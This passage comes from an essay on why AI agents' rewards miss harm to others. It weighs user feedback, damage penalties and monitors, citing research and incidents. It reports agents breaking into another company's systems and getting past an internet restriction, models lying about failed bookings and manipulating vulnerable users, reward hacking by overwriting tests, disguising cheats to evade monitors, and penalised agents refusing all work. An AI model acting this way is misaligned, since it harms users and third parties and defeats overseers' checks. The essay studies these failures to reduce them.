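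The two explanations predict different outcomes over the next few years. If inexperience is the cause, safeguards should improve everywhere as companies learn, as they did at AWS after an outage that Amazon considers trivial. If incentives are the cause, safeguards should improve mainly where failures hurt the company, and stay weak where outsiders bear the losses. Amazon's response to the retail outages fits both explanations. Railway's quick change to its deletion rules after the PocketOS incident probably does too, because the founder's complaint had spread worldwide by then.

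### Developers deciding whether to pause

A developer that delays releasing a model to keep training it loses sales immediately, while much of the benefit goes to people the model might have harmed. Competition further weakens the case for delay, because a rival may release something similar in the meantime.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

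A developer can reasonably argue against pausing alone. If a less careful developer takes over its customers, the public may end up no safer, and the cautious developer has less influence over how the technology develops. But every developer can reason the same way. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both race or 8 if both pause, and each bears 5 of the harm that racing causes. Both do better if both pause, because each ends up with 8 instead of 5. A developer that pauses alone, however, earns 2 and still bears the harm, which leaves it with −3, so neither wants to pause first.

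Developers can also face consequences themselves, as OpenAI did in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

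These decisions required OpenAI to give up a product launch in a fast-moving market and Anthropic to give up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built. The shelved release is the best evidence that developers don't just ignore harm, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer used the model. Still, caution also made commercial sense, since an agent that exceeds its authorised scope can damage the paying customer's systems as easily as a stranger's. OpenAI also took all of these steps after the July attack became public, when another incident would have damaged the company far more than the first.

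## Can feedback from real use close the gap?

Feedback from real use can close part of the gap, mainly for harm that is common, shows up quickly and affects the person giving the feedback. Under this proposal, the developer would score an agent by what happened after it acted, instead of by tests written in advance. A shop owner's lost records could then lower the agent's reward, by an amount that depends on which signal the developer collects.

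### How much of the loss each signal would register

In the running example, training stops favouring the shortcut once the reward registers about 2.5% of the 100,000 euros that a destroyed database costs.

| Signal | What the developer records | Share of the loss it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down when the agent reports that it has finished | 0%, or 0.05% if the damage is already visible |
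| Behaviour | Whether the user keeps the work, undoes it or asks for it again | 0% to about 1% |
| Delayed outcome | The state of the records or the accounts some weeks later | 2% to 100%, depending on whose accounts |
| Incident report | A description of the damage and its cost | Up to 100% of each reported case |

The rating reflects so little of the damage because a thumbs-down, like a failed test, carries the same penalty however serious the failure. A destroyed database counts as a loss of 50 euros, the same as any failed update.

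Behavioural signals cover more cases, since everyone who uses an agent produces them without pressing a button. But an undone update also counts as only one failure, unless the developer weights it by the work it caused. If an engineer paid 60 euros an hour spends two days on repairs, the weighted signal could register 960 euros, a little under 1% of the loss. If there is no backup, nobody can undo a deletion, so the worst damage may leave no such signal.

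A developer could capture the full outcome by checking the shop's records a month later. The deployer's own profit is probably easier to obtain, but training on it can go badly wrong. If the deployer bears 2% of the harm, its profit reflects only that share, and an agent trained on that profit learns to take the shortcut. The agent picks up the deployer's incentive even though the profit is measured accurately.

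Incident reports can describe the full damage, but if fewer than one victim in forty writes one, the reports cover too little of the total harm to discourage the shortcut.

### The case for rewards from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for training on consequences. It distinguishes grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment, from human prejudgement, which is an expert's rating of an action made without seeing its results. A health assistant's reward, for example, could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity instead of a doctor's opinion of its advice. People can also supply grounded rewards, for instance by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it instead of judging it from the recipe.

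Their main argument is that experts' knowledge limits the capability of an agent trained on their judgements, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. The same reasoning applies to caution. If a reviewer doesn't realise that a change to a live database is risky, the agent won't learn about the risk from the reviewer's approval, but it might learn about it from the state of the database afterwards.

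Silver and Sutton propose a two-level reward for general assistants, because a single measurement such as heart rate would be a poor goal. A neural network chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and the agent learns from the resulting score. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. If the agent starts to exploit one measurement, people complain and the reward changes. Silver and Sutton think this could correct many mistakes by trial and error, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

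This arrangement still depends on somebody noticing and objecting. Grounding a reward in real measurements makes it harder to satisfy with work that only looks good, but doesn't make the reward complete. The agent that loosens an electricity grid's safety thresholds to reduce outages, for example, is responding to a real measurement. The proposed measurements also include profit, sales, visits and likes, and an agent can raise all of them at someone else's expense.

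### A coding assistant trained on its users' replies

*The Verification Horizon* describes in detail how the Qwen Team trained a coding model on real use. The team collected conversations between senior software engineers at its own company and the coding assistant they used for everyday work. The engineers rarely gave explicit ratings, so the team judged each response by the engineer's next message. "No, revert it" counted as a rejection, and so did asking for the same thing again in different words. Moving straight on to a new request suggested approval.

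A language model labelled the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded separately whether the criticism was fair, because engineers sometimes blame an assistant that did exactly what they asked. This produced 535,737 labelled rounds from 125,528 conversations. Engineers complained about mistakes far more often than they praised good work. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the labels were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral.

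The team then compared three ways of training on the same data:

- Plain imitation copies all of the assistant's responses, including the ones that engineers rejected.
- Reweighted imitation pays slightly more attention to welcome responses and slightly less to rejected ones.
- Span-KTO makes welcome responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model, and imitates the neutral ones.

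On Aone-bench, the company's private software engineering benchmark, plain imitation scored 14.8% and Span-KTO scored 28.1%, which is the 13.3-point gain the team highlights. Both methods used the same conversations, so the comparison isolates the use of the engineers' reactions fairly well. But the baseline is weak, because nobody would choose to imitate responses that users had rejected if a better method were available. The experiment also doesn't compare user feedback with rewards from software tests, and outsiders can't check how closely the private tasks resemble the engineers' daily work.

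The gains on public benchmarks are smaller but still respectable. Span-KTO gained 5.6 points over plain imitation on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on a multilingual version. The choice of algorithm matters a lot, since reweighting gained only 1.0 point on SWE-bench Verified. Giving the rejected responses no weight made the model worse than plain imitation, with an average of 37.2% across three benchmarks compared with 41.8%, apparently because even rejected responses contain a lot of useful code.

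These engineers are close to ideal raters because they can read the code, they know what they wanted, and some of them will have to work with the result. A shop owner, by contrast, can't tell from a finished update whether the agent made a backup. But even the engineers' replies mostly reflect what they could see at the time, so a hidden fallback that skips bad records would probably pass as approved work. All five benchmarks measure whether the model completes tasks or follows instructions, not how well the code holds up over the following months.

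### What happened when ChatGPT trained on ratings

OpenAI used feedback from a much wider public, and the resulting model behaved so badly that OpenAI withdrew it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

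OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. We can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused without a version of the model trained on everything except them.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update on the strength of the users' response. A reward needs to be checked against evidence other than the feedback it is based on. OpenAI's trial measured thumbs-up ratings among other things, so a bias in those ratings could raise the model's reward in training and then make the finished model look good in the trial.

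But real use also exposed the problem. Within two days of the full release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Training on user ratings had probably made the model worse, but reading user feedback helped OpenAI find the fault. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

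### Learning which users to mislead

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse behaviour in simulation. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

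One of their settings resembles the database agent's situation. A user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). The ratings rewarded the assistant for reporting success, whether or not the booking had gone through. Checking whether the booking existed would have provided a better reward.

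In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with the model. Most rated responsible advice highly, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. This would not show up in average ratings or in a test that included no such users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

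Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety training, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model filter out problematic conversations, which worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The researchers created the vulnerable users themselves and wrote clues to their gullibility into the background information, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward bad advice or how easily a model could identify them. It does show that a small minority of such users can be enough to cause the problem. The GPT-4o episode later showed a milder, untargeted version in a real product, which makes the direction of the result more credible, but not its extremes.

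Williams and colleagues and the Qwen Team used related training algorithms, so the algorithm probably doesn't explain why one project produced models that lied and the other produced models that programmed better. The projects also differed in their users and in the model's opportunity to experiment. The Qwen model learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations, whereas the model in Williams and colleagues' simulations kept interacting with users and could discover by chance what pleased them. The Qwen Team hopes that continuing use will supply new feedback for repeated rounds of training, which would give its models the same opportunity to experiment.

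### Letting raters see what happened next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is really a forecast. A customer who has just accepted a chatbot's advice rates it by how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has shaped that expectation. Training on the rating therefore rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic. Their remedy is to show the rater an outcome first. In simplified form, the two ratings estimate:

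- **immediate value = E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation**
- **hindsight value = E[U], given what a simulator predicts about the world**

U is the benefit the user eventually gets, and E is its average over possible outcomes. The simulator doesn't receive the conversation, so a false claim made there can't improve the simulated outcome. The claim can only lead the customer to buy the wrong thing, which now counts against the chatbot.

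To test this, Liang and colleagues created a fictional shop in which a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a product with the feature scored up to 1, and less if the customer overpaid.

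One model trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real benefit to customers was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, the average rating was only 0.41, but the real benefit was 0.18.

Two hundred people then used two trained chatbots. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

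| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart before they saw the outcome, so a company comparing them by user ratings alone at that stage would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, although the participants followed a script and weren't spending their own money.

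This task doesn't seem to require a very good simulator. When Liang and colleagues replaced the larger model with a copy of the small model they were training, the real benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But predicting the outcome in their shop mostly means checking whether a television has the feature the customer asked for. They acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

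The shop's simulator could ignore what the chatbot said because the chatbot affected the outcome only through the customer's choice. The database agent acts directly, so its simulator has to take the agent's actions as input. Training could then favour harmful actions that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, much as it favours programs that exploit gaps in a test suite. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator doesn't prevent this.

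The simulator would also have to produce accidents at a realistic rate. At the correct rate, 10,000 simulated shortcuts would include about ten destroyed databases, and a rater would see some of them. There would be none if the simulator had never learned that a live change can go wrong. A developer could instead simulate an accident on purpose and weight it by its probability, but that probability is hard to estimate.

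### Late feedback, and which step to blame

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings get arbitrarily close to the ideal as the rater sees further ahead. The largest possible error is proportional to γᴺ⁺¹, where N is the number of steps the rater sees and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If each day counts 1% less than the previous day, γ is 0.99, and about 73% of the total weight still lies ahead after 30 days. That share takes roughly 230 days to fall to 10%. This is the worst case, and some consequences appear much sooner than others. A customer knows within minutes whether a television has the right resolution, while a company may need most of a year to find out whether its code is easy to maintain.

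By the time a complaint arrives, the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a complaint that takes three months to arrive is about a version that hardly anyone still uses. The developer can use the complaint to train a later version, but that version may be making different mistakes.

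Late feedback is also harder to assign to a particular action. Suppose the shop finds missing records at the end of a month in which the agent made 30 updates, one of them by the shortcut. If the developer can't tell which update did the damage and penalises all 30, 29 careful updates are penalised too. Over enough months, the shortcut still gets a higher average penalty, because accidents happen only in months when the agent uses it. But the agent needs many more accidents to learn to avoid the shortcut than it would if only the harmful update were penalised.

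Detailed logs would help here if the fault lies in something the agent did. In the PocketOS case, the damage also depended on Railway's instant deletions and a token that PocketOS had left in a file. Penalizing the model for the outcome might make it more careful with storage volumes, but it would not fix either of those problems.

### People who never rate the agent

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes a hypothetical agent that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces a stranger's reservation with the user's. The user sees a confirmed table and gives a thumbs-up. The stranger loses the table but can't give feedback, and may never find out why it happened.

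Asking for the rating later doesn't solve this. After a pleasant dinner, the user would rate the agent even higher. Liang and colleagues' measure of benefit also counts only what happens to the customer. A simulator could show the rater what happened to the stranger too, but the rating would then depend on how much the rater cares about strangers.

A developer can include outsiders' losses in the reward if someone records them. It could monitor whether the agent's requests slow down other people's websites, or give outsiders an easy way to complain. Both require the developer to look for losses it doesn't currently bear, and it has little reason to do that unless the law makes it report incidents. No rating system inside OpenAI would have recorded the hours that Hugging Face's staff spent on the July intrusion.

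### Somebody has to be harmed first

Even with perfect feedback, the database agent learns nothing about the danger of its shortcuts until one of them destroys a database. If accidents happen once in 1,000 shortcuts, it takes about 3,000 shortcuts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those 3,000 shortcuts would gain 7,500 euros from extra completions but cause an expected 300,000 euros of damage, paid mostly by the shop owners.

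A large developer could at least estimate the risk quickly. If its agents perform 100,000 such updates a day using the shortcut, they destroy about 100 databases on the first day, which is enough for a good estimate. A single deployer has too few updates on record to do this, so one of the advantages of feedback from use is that it can pool reports from many deployers, even if nobody turns those reports into a reward.

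Feedback works much better for small, frequent harm. The update script that hides unreadable records takes up a day of an engineer's time in one case out of 200. Among about 600 such scripts, there is a 95% chance of at least one such case, and the expected cost is 1,440 euros. Most companies would accept that as a normal cost of learning, especially if the company that pays also benefits.

Silver and Sutton imagine people becoming concerned about an agent that makes paperclips and correcting it before it uses up the planet's resources. This works when damage builds up gradually, because people have time to notice and intervene. PocketOS's storage volume disappeared in nine seconds, too quickly for that kind of correction. When damage is sudden, the useful warning is the risky step itself. A developer can search an agent's logs for direct changes to live databases and penalise them long before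 one goes wrong.

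## Can the reward itself be made to carry the cost of failure?

A developer who can reliably detect and quantify the harm from a failure can include it in the reward. This works fairly well for harm that follows from a recognisable step, such as changing a live database without a backup. It works badly for rare disasters, because a penalty large enough to match the damage also applies to every false alarm, and the agent may then score best by refusing to work.

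### A price on the destroyed database

In the running example, a destroyed database costs as much as 2,000 completed updates are worth. Suppose the developer adds a detector for destroyed records and charges the agent a fraction w of that cost:

**reward = C − w · 2,000 · H**

C is 1 if the agent completes the update, and H is 1 if the detector reports destroyed records. Otherwise each is 0. With a perfect detector, the average reward is 0.90 for the careful route and 0.95 − 2w for the shortcut, so the careful route scores higher if w is above 0.025. At w = 0.025, the penalty is the 50 points per database worked out earlier. The weight w works like the cost share in the first section, except that the developer can choose it.

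A penalty just above the threshold leaves no room for error. If accidents are ten times rarer on the developer's test databases than on real ones, w has to be above 0.25, or 500 points per database.

### When refusing every task scores best

Suppose the detector also flags 2% of safe attempts, perhaps because it counts removed duplicate rows as lost data. At 50 points per alarm, these false alarms lower the average reward for a safe attempt by 0.02 × 50 = 1.00 point.

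| Policy | Completed updates | Real damage | False alarms | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 0.90 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Shortcut | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Refuse every task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

False alarms reduce the expected reward of the careful route and the shortcut equally, so they don't change which of the two is better, but they can make both worse than refusing the task. With a 50-point penalty, refusing becomes the best policy once the false alarm rate exceeds 0.90/50, or 1.8%. Raising the penalty to match the full 2,000 points of damage requires a more accurate detector, because the limit falls to 0.045%, or about one false alarm in 2,200 safe attempts.

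The developer could also penalize refusals. If the agent loses half a point for refusing, it goes back to work. But an agent that finds the backup system out of order would then do better by taking the shortcut (−0.10) than by refusing (−0.50).

False alarms matter much less when the penalty is about the same size as the reward for success. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on coding problems whose tests it could overwrite. A correct solution earned up to 3.5 points. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and made random mistakes, overwriting the tests earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems. Heavier penalties could backfire. When Wong and colleagues used real monitors, doubled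 the penalty and scaled it with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of the runs ended with a model that returned only wrong answers.

### Charging for the risky step

Much of this difficulty goes away if the developer penalizes the step that creates the risk, whether or not it ends in damage. Each direct change to the live database adds 100 euros of expected harm, which equals the value of two completed updates. A penalty of 2 points for each such change has the same average effect as a penalty of 2,000 points for each destroyed database, and the agent can learn from it without destroying anything. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of careful attempts, they lose 0.04 points on average and still average 0.86, compared with −1.05 for the shortcut.

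The developer still has to know which steps are risky and estimate how risky they are. The estimate can be rough, since any penalty well above 0.05 is enough to deter the shortcut.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with penalties of this kind. A program checks each command against fixed rules and penalizes each command that breaks one, while the agent still earns its usual reward for finishing the task. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small Qwen model trained with penalties broke the rules 0.66 times per task, compared with 3.71 times for the version trained on outcomes alone. The model trained with penalties also issued about three times as many productive commands, so the penalties hadn't made it passive.

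Neither version could do much of the work, however. They solved 9.7% and 12.2% of the tasks, a difference within the noise, so the test can't show whether the penalties would hold back a competent agent. On easier system-administration and customer-service tasks that Li and Shi built themselves, success stayed high and violations nearly disappeared. (Li works for Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in agents of this kind.)

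Li and Shi also reproduced the refusal problem. When they removed the reward for finishing and kept only the penalty, the model solved nothing in any run. They advise developers never to penalise a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. Their full method also rewards the safe alternative and starts with a few demonstrations of it. Without those additions, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that both finished the work and followed the rules.

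### Grading that prices errors

Refusing is sometimes the right choice, but most grading never rewards it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, including SWE-bench, grade this way.

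They propose putting a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability c then expects

**c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)**

which is positive only if c is greater than t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering, and one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point. Some national exams in India use penalties for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

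By the same formula, a damage penalty of 50 points makes an attempt worthwhile only if the model is at least 98% sure, and a penalty of 2,000 points raises that threshold to 99.95%.

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. Their confidence target therefore sets how sure a model should be before it answers, and every wrong answer to a given question gets the same penalty. An agent graded this way would lose as many points for misspelling a column name as for deleting the table.

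Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers is not enough to make it respond appropriately. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' scores collapsed as the stated penalty rose. They would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer whenever their own stated confidence was too low.

Training on the penalty also failed at first. Wu and colleagues put randomly chosen targets in the training questions, but their model hallucinated about as often whatever the target. They blamed the noise of learning so many targets at once. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a simpler cause in the training algorithm. Like the one in LEGO-RL, it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. If a group contains only two different rewards, the result doesn't depend on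 how far apart they are.

If seven of the eight attempts in a group complete the update and one destroys the database, the destructive attempt has an advantage of −2.65 after the division, whether the penalty was 5 points or 2,000. On this scale, the shortcut's higher completion rate adds roughly 0.12 per attempt and its accidents subtract roughly 0.003, so training would keep favouring the shortcut however large the developer made the penalty.

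He and colleagues dropped the division, but large penalties dominated the updates and made training unstable. They solved this by gradually shrinking the rewards for questions with high targets during training. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting small Qwen model declined to answer about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%.

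An accuracy of 81% is still well short of the 90% target. The largest shortfall was on a quiz of short factual questions, where the model could answer about one question in twenty correctly but attempted too many. A penalty can't make a model hold back when it overestimates its chance of being right. These were all question-answering tasks, and the largest penalty in training was 9 points, so the results are weak evidence about agents whose mistakes cost thousands.

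A developer can also train the model to report its confidence and let someone else decide how to act on it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score to the reward for correct answers. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so a model that claims 90% confidence and is wrong loses 0.81.

Such a reward can encourage deliberate wrong answers if its confidence penalty is too large relative to its reward for correctness. Suppose the penalty counts triple, and a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right. An honest answer with 60% confidence earns 0.60 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12 on average. If the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence, it earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) calls this confidence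 reward hacking, finds that it can arise on practical datasets, and provides methods for constructing rewards that rule it out.

### When training on the true costs makes predictions worse

Even when a developer knows exactly how bad each error is, building that into training can be a mistake. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers, including one that looks for disease in chest X-rays. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers commonly build this into training by giving pneumonia cases 99 times the weight. Autor and colleagues compared that with training the same model without weights and adjusting its predictions afterwards.

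With two possible diagnoses, the adjustment turns a predicted probability q into

**99q / (99q + 1 − q)**

A 1% chance of pneumonia becomes 50%, the point at which the system starts to flag the patient. The researchers repeated each comparison five times, giving the extra weight to one disease or one kind of picture at a time.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Reduction in cost-weighted prediction error from adjusting afterwards | Improvement in the final decisions |
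|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats, in everyday photographs | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, in everyday photographs | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In every case, adjusting afterwards gave better predictions on average, even by the weighted measure that the other model had trained on. The final decisions improved much less, because a better probability changes a decision only if the probability crosses the threshold. The improvement was large enough to matter for pneumonia but made no difference for an enlarged heart.

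Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that the model must both learn to tell sick patients from healthy ones and choose what to report given what it has learned. The weights give it the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn. Suppose a closer look at an X-ray would raise the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 90%. Without weights, the model's best prediction changes by 40 percentage points. With them, it moves from 99.0% to 99.9%, so the model gains little by looking more closely. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, since engineers would offset the change by adjusting the size of the training steps. The effect can also reverse at extreme probabilities, and Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might work better where the early learning is very easy.

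They say their approach generalises, but they tested it only on classifiers, and the advice to leave costs out of training doesn't carry over directly to agents. Training still corrects an unweighted classifier each time it misses a case of pneumonia, even though it doesn't account for how serious the miss is. If an agent is rewarded only for completing its task, training doesn't correct it at all for destroying a database. Engineers can also adjust a classifier's predictions before anyone acts on them, whereas an agent's deletion takes effect before they can intervene.

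The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a model trained to predict how likely each step is to destroy data, with a separate rule that factors in the cost of that loss before the step goes ahead. Each deployer could then enter its own costs. For the database agent, the shortcut gains 2.50 euros, so the rule would have to block it whenever the chance of losing 100,000 euros is above 1 in 40,000. It would be hard to train a predictor that is accurate at such low probabilities.

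Heavy penalties may damage an agent's learning even more than a classifier's. The classifier gets the correct label for every X-ray, whatever it predicted, but an agent learns only from what it tries. If penalties lead it to refuse early in training, it stops learning which updates were safe.

He and colleagues ran something close to a test of this question on language models. They compared their own method, which trains on the penalties directly, with one that trains the model to report its confidence and applies the threshold afterwards. On a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, reporting confidence did better with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), while training on the penalties did better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). Neither approach is clearly better for language models, and which one does better may depend on model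 size.

### Watching the attempt or repairing the test

Penalties for damage rely on the agent having to do the work to earn the reward. Coding agents can often pass the tests without doing the work, and developers have tried penalising this cheating and fixing the tests.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a monitor that examines the whole trajectory, including the agent's commands, its network access and the files it opened. It looks for patterns such as opening the original fix online, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, an automated reviewer checks recent attempts for new tricks and adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns.

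The team tested the monitor with one model, Qwen-Turbo, on three versions of SWE-bench. The share of attempts that passed by a listed trick fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a company that compared only test results would pick the model that cheats.

The team used the same monitor to train the model and to judge the result, so any attempt that uses a trick the monitor can't detect counts as clean. The improvement is large enough that at least part of it is probably real, but someone would need to check a sample independently to say how much.

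Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, leave the reward alone and fix the test environment during training. An attempt that cheats keeps its reward that time. Meanwhile, detectors look for evidence in what the code does when it runs, such as reading a file that contains the answers. When they find some, a second model writes a repair, and the system installs it only if it passes three checks:

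- The task description and the existing tests are intact.
- The trick no longer works.
- Known good solutions still pass.

These checks also handle false alarms, where the detectors mistake a valid solution for a trick. A repair would then have to make that solution fail while other valid solutions still pass, which a faithful repair can't do. The detectors raised 448 such false alarms, and the checks rejected every resulting repair.

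Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 small Python projects with eight kinds of weakness in their tests. The table gives the average share of training attempts in which the model cheated, and the share of 120 new tasks that the trained model solved honestly at least once in eight tries.

| Defence during training | Attempts that cheated | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
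| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads the reasoning and the code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads only the code | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from detectors that run the code | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignoring flagged attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repair gave the best results, but penalties based on the code or its execution reduced cheating almost as much. They did worse on new tasks because they also punished good work. The monitor that read only the code wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, penalising about 86 of them for each real trick it caught. This is a milder form of the false alarm problem in the database example.

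Lu and colleagues argue that penalties can teach a model to conceal its cheating. When the penalty came from a monitor that read the model's reasoning, the model began to describe loading the test answers as "cache preheating", and within 70 training steps the monitor was catching fewer than 1% of the tricks. Detection didn't collapse under the two other penalties. Relabelling a trick doesn't help when the detector runs the code, because the model can avoid the penalty only if it stops reading the answers. However, Wong and colleagues found that models could also learn to evade monitors that had no access to their reasoning.

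Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to commercial agents. Each task was a single edit rather than a long sequence of actions, every run used the same random seed, and the model had learned from 3,000 examples of cheating before the experiment began. Lu and colleagues list agents that work with databases and outside services as a subject for future work.

### Penalties for side effects

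Researchers have also tried to penalise damage without listing it in advance. Early proposals, from 2016 and 2017, penalised large or irreversible changes to the agent's surroundings. A later one, relative reachability, charges the agent for making desirable situations harder to reach. Turner, who wrote the essay on reward discussed in the first section, and colleagues generalised this in 2020 as attainable utility preservation. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its formula as

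**R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / scale**

R is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and a₀ is a baseline such as doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still pursue another goal i after the action. For the database agent, the other goals might include producing a sales report or refunding last week's orders. Deleting the records would ruin its ability to do any of these, so the penalty would be high even without a rule about deletion. Correcting one price would barely affect that ability, so the penalty would be small.

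Overman and Bayati point out that computing every Qᵢ requires finding the best strategy for each extra goal, and that the theory gives no principled way to choose λ, the strength of the penalty. They replace the Qᵢ with scores from other models or simple checks, and apply the penalty while the agent is working instead of during training. λ rises after each harmful action and falls a little after each safe one. They prove that the long-run rate of harmful actions converges to a target the user sets. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the actual rates were close to the targets.

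The guarantee covers how often harm happens but not how bad it is. Even a target of one harmful action per 1,000 would allow the database agent to destroy records as often as the shortcut does. The system must also observe a failure before it can respond.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalised side effects among language-model agents that did favours for one another. Some of these favours could damage an absent team's work. The penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports of the errors caused by earlier favours seemed to help agents choose safer ways to grant requests.

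### Which costs each design can price

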